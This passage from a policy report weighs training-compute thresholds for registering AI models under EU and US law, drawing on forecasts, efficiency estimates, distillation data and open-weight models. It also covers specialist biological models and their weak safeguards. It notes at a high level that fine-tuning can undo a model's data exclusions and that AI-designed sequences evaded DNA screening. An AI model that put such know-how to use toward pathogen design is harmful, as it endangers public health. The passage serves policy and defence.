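Both forecasts did reasonably well on past data, but Epoch AI's test was harder. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell inside Kumar and Manning's intervals, but their model had been fitted to data from 2017 to 2023, so this mainly confirms that it fits. They also estimated 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, close to the 24 Epoch AI had found, but they had set that year's largest model to its known size. Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would appear in 2024. Its predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds, and by 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019.

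A straight line between Kumar and Manning's year-end medians gives 34 models above 10^25 in mid-2025. Epoch AI's list from that time has 33, plus the 22 doubtful cases. That is a good match, though the forecast was only a few months old.

No count from 2026 appears good enough to test either forecast. Kumar and Manning's medians imply nearly 60 models above 10^25 by the end of May 2026. The secondary report of "more than 30" that month is compatible with both 60 and hardly any growth since mid-2025. For 10^26, Kumar and Manning cite two publicly available models in April 2025, and no comparable later total seems to be public.

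A count below the forecast would be hard to interpret. Developers of closed models now disclose so little that a shortfall could mean fewer large training runs or just fewer published details. It could also mean that developers had followed OpenAI's example with GPT-5 and built better models with less compute, which would leave those models off the register.

### Fixed and relative thresholds

According to Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, developers will be releasing 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP a year by 2028, only about 15 of them within a factor of ten of the largest. Roughly two-thirds of the models newly subject to the EU's presumption would then be ordinary for their time. A regulator could avoid this by setting the threshold relative to the largest known model, for example at a tenth of its training compute.

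Suppose the largest model was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the relative threshold is one-tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25. A developer releases a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and has to register it. A year later, the training compute of the largest model has grown 4.6-fold to 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and the threshold has risen to 2.3 × 10^26. Another developer can now release an identical model without registering it. If the first model could help an attacker break into hospital software, so could the second. In practice, the second developer would probably get a more capable model from the same compute, because training methods improve from year to year.

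The best defence of the relative threshold is that the hospitals have had a year to prepare. This argument holds only if someone found the capability in the first model and the hospitals used the time. If nobody tested for it, the second model is as dangerous as the first, and the authority is less likely to hear about it.

A relative threshold also has practical problems. Erben, Negele and colleagues discuss several in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers would find it harder to plan, and the leading laboratories could influence the threshold through what they disclose. A laboratory could raise the threshold for all its competitors by announcing a very large training run, or hold it down by keeping the run secret.

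Kumar and Manning describe a version that fixes the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period. That would give developers some notice. But Erben and colleagues estimate that a typical training run lasts two to six months, so the threshold could still change during a run.

### The proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, arguing that the lower figure would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They thought a compute threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models and works poorly for tracking a given level of capability over time. The study is external advice and does not represent the Commission's position.

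They acknowledge reasons both to lower and to raise the threshold. Training becomes more efficient each year, so the same capabilities take less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Society's adaptation and the limited number of evaluators are reasons to raise it. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide for deciding how many evaluators to hire.

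Raising the threshold once would keep the list short only briefly. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are that 17 new models will pass 10^26 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028, so the number exceeds the target of 10 to 20 from 2027. Erben and colleagues therefore propose reviewing the threshold twice a year and expect regular increases in line with the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. Each new threshold would have to allow for compute doubling before the next review. This would work much like a relative threshold, with the advantage that officials could decline to raise it if they had evidence that models below the new level were dangerous.

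Erben and colleagues identify two developments that could defeat this approach. Developers might improve existing models after the main training run with little extra compute, or training efficiency might improve faster than the largest runs grow. They saw no sign of the first in 2025, but GPT-5 looks like at least a partial case. For models that match earlier frontier models with less compute, they would first rely on other powers, such as the Commission's power to designate individual models, and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

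### The dispute over updating it

Pressure to raise the threshold began before the systemic-risk duties applied. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice had assumed that these duties would apply to only about five to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to use its existing tools, including raising the threshold, adding criteria other than compute and giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

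Their estimate counts companies, so the list of models could still be long. If 15 companies each release three models above the threshold in a year, the Commission would receive 45 notifications, about the number that Kumar and Manning's median implies for 2028. New York's register would grow more slowly because it lists companies rather than models, and only companies with large revenues.

Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules* reports that the German government asked that autumn for criteria beyond computing power. Germany made this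 request as part of a wider reform of EU digital law, but the Commission had preferred to keep the two matters separate. The resulting amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, and did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

An internal Commission document from February listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The same document gave lower priority to further rules on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). The Act's existing criteria still apply, but postponing this work is awkward because designation is the main safeguard for models that a higher threshold would no longer cover.

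Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and several EU governments had urged it to. Enforcement began in August with the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have changed it since.

### Raising the threshold or keeping it

The legal argument for raising the threshold is that the Act's systemic-risk class is meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A presumption that mostly catches older or middling models no longer fits that definition, and it burdens developers whose models probably don't belong in the class.

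The more pressing argument is about staff capacity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that 32 new models will pass 10^25 FLOP that year, which leaves about one staff member per model. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, there would be two per model.

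Hiring would achieve the same thing. The leaders of the drafting group wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, or about two for each of the 48 new models forecast to exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028. These ratios are crude, since staff have other work, some models never reach the EU market, and variants of one model may need little separate attention. But they suggest that a unit of 100 could manage the workload under the present threshold.

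One argument for keeping the 10^25 threshold is that raising it tenfold would exclude most of the models it covers. Of the roughly 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025, only two were above 10^26, so the higher threshold would have excluded more than 90% of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's estimates. The excluded share is smaller now because more models are above 10^26, but on the median forecast it would still be about two-thirds at the end of 2026.

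A low threshold also makes mistakes easier to correct, since developers have good reason to contest being classified but not to volunteer for it. The case for a low threshold gets stronger every year as training improves, because a new model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP tends to be more capable than an older one trained with the same amount.

The arguments about cost and capacity mostly concern the work that follows a notification. The notifications are short, and even a small unit could read 48 of them a year. But the Act uses one threshold for both the notification and the heavier duties, so raising it to save evaluators' time would also end early notices for models below the new threshold. The Commission would no longer be notified before a developer trained a model planned at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and might first hear of it at release.

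## Measured capabilities of general models below the thresholds

Whether a register can safely ignore a general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or even 6 × 10^25, depends on how well training compute predicts what the model can do. Compute is a fairly good predictor of the best score that models of a given size are likely to reach, but a much worse predictor of any one model's score. The compute needed for a given score also keeps falling.

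### Compute and test scores

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It related each model's training compute to its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, controlling for developer and release period. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a model's score from 30% to 49%.

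Compute had a strong average effect on scores but explained only 32% of their variation. Compute, developer and release period together left between 32% and 47% of the variation unexplained, depending on which models the analysis included.

Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. A model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold, would match an inefficient one trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is New York's threshold.

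Compute matters more for the highest-scoring models, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to it. The exact share is doubtful. They compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 and report that the compute used to train top models grew nearly 5,000-fold. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A five-thousandth of that would train a 70-billion-parameter model on only about 30 billion tokens, which is implausibly few. Either they used a much higher figure for GPT-4.5 or they measured growth from a different model.

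*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the best models with a given amount of pre-training compute can perform once developers have finished training them, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know. It uses about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and, for each of six tests, fits a curve that 98% of the models should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, the curves are at 83% for following instructions, 56% for MMLU-Pro, 54% for hard maths problems and 42% for graduate-level science.

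A curve fitted to one period's models usually still applied to the next period's. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2%. The main exception was maths, where newer models repeatedly scored above the curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also finds that test accuracy rises predictably with training compute. So for most skills, compute sets something like a ceiling, and many models score well below it.

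The ceiling excludes the top-scoring 2% of versions by design, about 140 of 7,000. Some of those scores may be errors or the result of training aimed at the test, but these are the models a safety regulator would want to examine.

How much size matters also depends on the skill. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the maths test over the period they studied, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size would take only 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP even with 36 trillion tokens, the amount in one of the European Commission's examples. That is less than a third of the EU's threshold.

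### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Developers improve algorithmic efficiency by finding better model designs, training methods and data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei and a study of open models, which all imply that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about three or four each year.

Suppose it falls threefold. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. It would reach the EU's threshold after

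t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

At the same rate, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would be as capable as one trained with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold. The American state laws use the same figure, so a model can now stay below the threshold even if matching it in 2023 would have taken almost 30 times that much compute.

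Other estimates give very different times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each with its own fixed training recipe, to estimate how much scores rise with extra compute, and attributes the rest of the progress to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold each year. The result depends heavily on the family, with central estimates of fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1, and the full range is from no improvement to 50-fold. At the central estimate, a developer that never increased its training compute would still gain about 0.3 points a year, more than half of the 0.55 gained by the best models.

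*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is at the low end, finding 1.6-fold when model size and training data stay the same. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the cheapest model so far to reach each level of capability.

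| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Progress with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 4.9 years |
| Worked example | Any fixed capability | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
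| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each level | 60-fold | 7 months |

Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement, which would help explain why the estimate with fixed data is so low. MIRI's measure is the most relevant to registries, because harm can come from the first low-compute model to reach a dangerous level rather than from the average one. It is also the most easily distorted, because a single model can set the record for lowest compute if its compute figure is underestimated or if it was trained to do well on the tests.

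The savings also seem to depend on scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the period's main innovations. Even after adding estimates from other research, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. They attribute most of the rest to developers' switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older design grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as the researchers required more accurate predictions.

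This is somewhat reassuring about very small models, whose compute requirements may have fallen more slowly than the headline estimates imply. It is less reassuring about models just below 10^25 FLOP, which are far larger than any tested in these experiments. The largest model tested had 29 million parameters, so the results for large models are extrapolations.

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a compute threshold must keep falling to cover the same capability. It also points out that this can't go on forever, because if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments could no longer rely on tracking compute.

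### Reinforcement learning, distillation and computation at the time of use

Some common ways of improving a model or making it cheaper to run also weaken the link between its training compute and its abilities. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. It works best when a computer can check the result, as in maths and programming.

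Zhang and colleagues compared models that had only been pre-trained with the best models after further training. On knowledge tests, the pre-trained models were already close to the ceiling, but on maths and following instructions they were far below it. The compute total defined in the laws includes reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show which skills the developer chose to train. This matters because a FLOP spent on practising one skill can improve that skill far more than a FLOP of general pre-training.

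Hacking is probably closer to maths than to general knowledge in this respect, because a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked. If so, the ceiling on MMLU-Pro is a poor guide to how well a small model could learn to hack.

Developers often train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation, because the smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's answers. In the table, AIME and MATH are maths tests and GPQA covers graduate-level science. The compute figures for the smaller models assume that they were pre-trained on as much text as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

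| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

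The 7-billion-parameter model scores within five points of R1 on MATH with about a fifth of the compute, but 22 points behind it on GPQA. The smallest model still scores 84% on MATH, but its GPQA score is not far above the 25% that random guessing among four answers would produce.

The distillation takes very little compute. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that comes to 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 0.02% of its pre-training compute.

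Epoch AI concludes from this and other evidence that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, and can cut it far more for a narrow skill. It would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. This only partly reduces the concern about small models missing from a registry, because one narrow skill can be enough to do serious damage.

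Developers also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. It can reason at greater length before answering, or make several attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a certain programming task one time in 20, and a program can check each solution. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice. The extra attempts take very little computation compared with training. R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Fifty attempts of that length take 3.7 × 10^16 FLOP, about a hundred-millionth of what it took to train R1.

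*Beyond Training* adds that a model can become much more capable when a developer connects it to tools, memory and software that lets it work through many steps. A company that builds better software of this kind can therefore make a model more capable months after its release, without further training.

OpenAI's small reasoning models combine these practices. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini each probably took less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train, because they are small. On Ho and colleagues' scale, they scored 2.16, 2.29 and 2.47 when set to reason at length. GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, though Epoch AI estimates that its training took more than six times the threshold. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for any of these models, and its mini models tend to be worse at recalling facts. Even so, the scores are good evidence that models below the threshold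 have outperformed one above it across a broad set of tests.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It built the model by giving DeepSeek-V3 further training, much of it reinforcement learning. On some tests R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models.

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Epoch AI puts its training compute, including V3's, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Run backwards, the standard formula gives the amount of training data this would correspond to:

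D ≈ (4 × 10^24) / (6 × 3.7 × 10^10) ≈ 1.8 × 10^13

That is about 18 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large model of the time. An official who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that R1 was at about seven times the EU's threshold, when it was actually at about 40% of it.

Epoch AI estimates that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so DeepSeek's R1 may have come close to o1's performance with a tenth of the compute. The estimate is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for further training. DeepSeek also had the advantage of knowing that a reasoning model could work. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated and doubts that efficiency alone can usually make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

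R1 is strong evidence that a model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP can come close to the leading models on difficult reasoning tests, but weak evidence that a developer can lead the field with little compute. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published enough about its Kimi K2 for a direct calculation. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has 32 billion active parameters and had 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training data:

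6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Its successor, K3, came out in July 2026 and is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot does not appear to have published the amount of training data. NVIDIA lists it as undisclosed, and genaiassembling's detailed summary, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, gives no token count.

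Pre-training K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. K3 probably exceeded the threshold anyway, because Moonshot then trained nine specialised teacher models and distilled them into the final one. It also created 51.2 million isolated software environments for reinforcement learning and testing. But this is an inference from K2, and nobody outside the company can confirm whether K3 exceeded the threshold. To reach 10^26 in pre-training alone, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as K2.

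The same calculation shows how much data would take other models over the EU's threshold.

| Model | Active parameters | Known training compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Side of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 4 × 10^24, estimated | 45 trillion | Below |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24, pre-training only | 52 trillion | Probably below |
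| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | Unknown | 34 trillion | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | Unknown | 16 trillion | Unknown, probably above |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not stated; based on K3 | Unknown, but more than K3 | About 16 trillion if the same as K3 | Unknown, probably above |

Moonshot AI says K3's design, data and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. The two models came out about a year apart, so this one company's progress is close to the threefold rate in the worked example. If K3 did take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, matching it with K2's methods would have taken about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

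K3 was very close to the best closed models when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that only Claude Fable 5 did better on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-step office work. K3.1 Pro followed in October. Moonshot made it by putting far more compute into K3's post-training, according to Asianet Newsable's *Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K3.1 Pro 3-Trillion-Parameter AI Model*. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line software work, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%.

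K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, compared with 55.95% for K3, according to Asianet Newsable. The gain followed further training of an existing model, using an unknown amount of compute. An official who received a notification giving K3.1 Pro's total compute to two significant figures could not tell from it which skills the extra training had improved.

K3.1 Pro is probably below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, unless its post-training used much more compute than its pre-training. If it is below the threshold, an open-weight model that those laws don't cover comes close to one of the best closed models on a test of software work. The result is weaker evidence about the EU's threshold, which K3.1 Pro has probably passed.

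Hacking results are harder to compare with compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026, about half a year behind closed models, but it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 falls above or below 10^25. The maths and reasoning results make it plausible that a model below 10^25 could be strong at hacking, but confirming this would require a published compute figure and a hacking test result for the same model.

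### Hooker's critique and Heim and Koessler's defence

In 2024, before R1 and most of these measurements, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted. *Beyond Training* summarises her as arguing that regulators wrongly assumed a stable relationship between training compute and risk, and ignored what developers could do with a model after training. The same year, Heim and Koessler defended a compute threshold only as a first filter.

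Later evidence supports Hooker's point about individual models. Efficiency varies 41-fold within one company, so two models with the same compute can differ greatly in capability. Hooker's point about computation at the time of use has held up even better, since small reasoning models have surpassed GPT-4.5, probably using less than a sixth of its training compute.

Hooker's further argument, from 2025, that bigger models are not reliably better is only partly right. Zhang and colleagues examined it and found that small models had nearly caught up with larger ones in maths, but larger models kept a clear lead on MMLU-Pro. On most of their tests, the best attainable score for a given amount of compute was also more stable than expected from her critique.

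That stability is the best evidence for Heim and Koessler's filter. A regulator looking for the models with the broadest abilities will find many of them near the top of a list sorted by compute. False alarms are tolerable because testing will clear the harmless models, but a model that the filter misses is never tested. The o-series mini models and R1 suggest that such misses are already common for reasoning skills at the 10^25 threshold, and the problem will get worse if the threshold stays fixed.

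Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training was reasonable for the fine-tuning of the time, but it is now outdated. K3.1 Pro differs from K3 mainly in having much more training after pre-training, so a register that recorded only pre-training would show the two models as identical.

Many policy advisers now consider thresholds useful but insufficient. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds imperfect but often necessary. They advise lawmakers to provide for changing what a threshold measures as well as its value. The efficiency estimates imply that lawmakers would have to cut a compute threshold to about a third of its previous value every year to keep catching the same capabilities, while the pressure in Europe has been to raise it.

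## Specialist biological models trained with little compute

Biological AI models are more specialized than chatbots. They are trained on protein sequences, DNA or other biological data, and researchers use them to predict what a sequence does or to design a new one, such as a protein that attaches to a particular target. The same abilities could help someone modify a pathogen.

Evo 2, an open model from the Arc Institute in California, works much like a language model. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA, as they describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Mutations to which the model assigns a low probability are more likely to be harmful, which helps researchers interpret genetic variants. The model can also write stretches of new DNA as long as the genome of a simple bacterium.

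### Too little compute and too little generality

The standard formula for training compute works for Evo 2, which has 40.3 billion parameters and saw 9.3 trillion DNA letters in training:

6 × (4.03 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about 1/44 of the American states' threshold. The table compares it with other large biological models. The figures for the EDEN family of DNA models come from their developer, Basecamp Research, the figure for the smaller Evo 2 comes from the formula, and the rest come from Brixi and colleagues.

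| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold | Above the revoked US threshold for biology (10^23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 2.25 × 10^24 | 23% | Yes |
| EDEN, largest version | 1.95 × 10^24 | 20% | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% | Yes |
| xTrimo, largest version | 6.0 × 10^23 | 6% | Yes |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1% | Borderline |
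| Evo 1 | 1.26 × 10^22 | 0.1% | No |

Basecamp Research calls EDEN comparable in scale to GPT-4-class models, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 11 times as much training compute. ESM3, a protein model, is listed with 98 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, which imply only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is less than its listed training compute, so its developer probably trained it on the same data more than once.

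The largest biological models could pass 10^25 FLOP fairly soon, although Epoch AI found none above it in mid-2025. Evo 2 would need only 4.4 times as much compute to reach that level. Most biological models use far less compute. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that compute and dataset sizes grew quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a newer Epoch AI survey, suggests that growth slowed because the quantity and quality of data seem to limit these models more than compute does.

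A biological model of any size must also count as general-purpose to fall under the EU's rules. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now* argues that some already do. The European Commission's guidelines refer to models that generate "language" and mention natural language only in a list of examples. If protein sequences count as a language, the largest ESM3 model qualifies, since its training compute is well above the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models.

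This reading is strained, because the European Commission elsewhere explains "language" as text or audio. The article's fallback argument is that such models are versatile enough to qualify without meeting the usual criterion. That argument is more promising for a model like Evo 2, which handles DNA, RNA and proteins from every branch of life. If the Commission accepted either argument, it could designate a biological model as having systemic risk, even one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

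### The Global Risk Index

The best-known attempt to rate these tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) sets out the method. The team collected 1,131 tools: 890 from a literature search, 196 from experts and 45 from targeted searches. It shortlisted 367 that might have frontier capabilities, then chose 57 to cover a range of tasks, designs and abilities relevant to misuse. The tools fell into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens.

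RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gave each of 57 tools a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. It rated 13 tools Red, the level of most concern, and 15 Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Several Red tools can perform functions such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape the immune system.

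The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that eight of the 13 top-rated tools (61.5%) were fully open source. This share partly reflects the scoring method, because availability counted toward the rating. A tool with the same abilities behind an access check would presumably have scored lower and might not have been rated Red. A fairer comparison is with all 57 tools, 82.5% of which had at least one open-source component, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Partial openness was therefore normal among leading tools, whatever their rating.

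The 23% Red rate also doesn't represent the whole field, because the team chose its finalists for variety among the most advanced tools. An ordinary drug-design model is much less likely to be Red. The scores are a form of triage, so a Red rating is better read as a reason to test a tool than as proof that it can do harm. Zakaria recommends urgently testing the priority tools in greater depth, including by trying to elicit dangerous results.

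### Safeguards and what removes them

Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, and this figure overstates how common safeguards are among specialist tools, because the survey also includes general-purpose language models. Of the frontier language models, 95% had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the rest, or about 17 models. An earlier survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards on 3% of 375 biological tools. Developers also rarely check for danger before release. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had a documented risk assessment.

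Evo 2 is one of the exceptions. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, animals and plants, from its training data. In their tests, the model predicted the DNA of such viruses poorly, its scores did not correlate with how well human viral proteins function, and deliberate attempts to make it produce such proteins gave effectively random results.

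This is unusually good evidence for a safeguard, but it applies only to Evo 2 as released. Anyone can download the parameters, and Brixi and colleagues warn that further training for a particular task may get around the exclusion. Epoch AI makes the same point about open-weight models in general. Further training is common in this field, where about one model in five is adapted from an existing one. Developers built 58 of the models in the survey on the ESM-2 family of protein models.

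Some developers control who can use their models. For example, Google DeepMind limits its protein-design tool AlphaProteo to selected researchers. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* recommends matching access controls to a tool's risk and checking who is asking for access. But only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely through a developer-controlled interface.

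### Laboratory skill, materials and DNA screening

A dangerous design in a computer file can't harm anyone until someone makes it, which takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials. Companies that manufacture DNA to order can also screen requests for dangerous sequences. Specialist biology models themselves require substantial expertise to use and coordinate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*.

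The same tools can weaken DNA screening. Zakaria describes how Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated sequences could preserve harmful protein structures while evading the screening software that DNA companies use. The discovery led to better detection methods, so screening remains worthwhile, but only if companies keep updating it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents in biology, recommends restricting the ability to evade screening in all models, while allowing vetted users access to some other sensitive laboratory skills.

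In another case that Zakaria reports, researchers used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built the viruses, which infected and killed *E. coli* in the laboratory. This is strong evidence that AI can help produce a working virus, but much weaker evidence of a danger to people, because bacteriophages don't infect humans and the researchers already had the necessary skills and equipment.

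A less skilled attacker gains more from combining tools than from any single one. The Belfer Center considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, since language models and open-source biological tools can help users find literature, reason through procedures and solve problems. Zakaria warns that connecting specialist tools to a general AI system that plans and repeats the work could make misuse easier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) already describes biological tools as components of increasingly automated workflows. Controlled studies discussed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggest that AI systems help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, though the report calls for larger studies to confirm this.

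The case that specialist tools have already raised real-world risk is therefore fairly weak. The tools probably give the most help to people who could already do advanced laboratory work, and those people still face practical obstacles. The case for tracking the tools is stronger, because nobody can recall an open model if those obstacles later weaken.

General-purpose models are also starting to perform the tasks of specialist models. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and code, and that an internal research model matched or beat specialist models on many design tasks. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. Specialist models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and predicting a protein's complete structure remained a weakness. A register limited to specialist biological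 models would omit GPT-6.2, although a general register is much more likely to include a model of that kind than a small protein model.

### A lower compute threshold for biology

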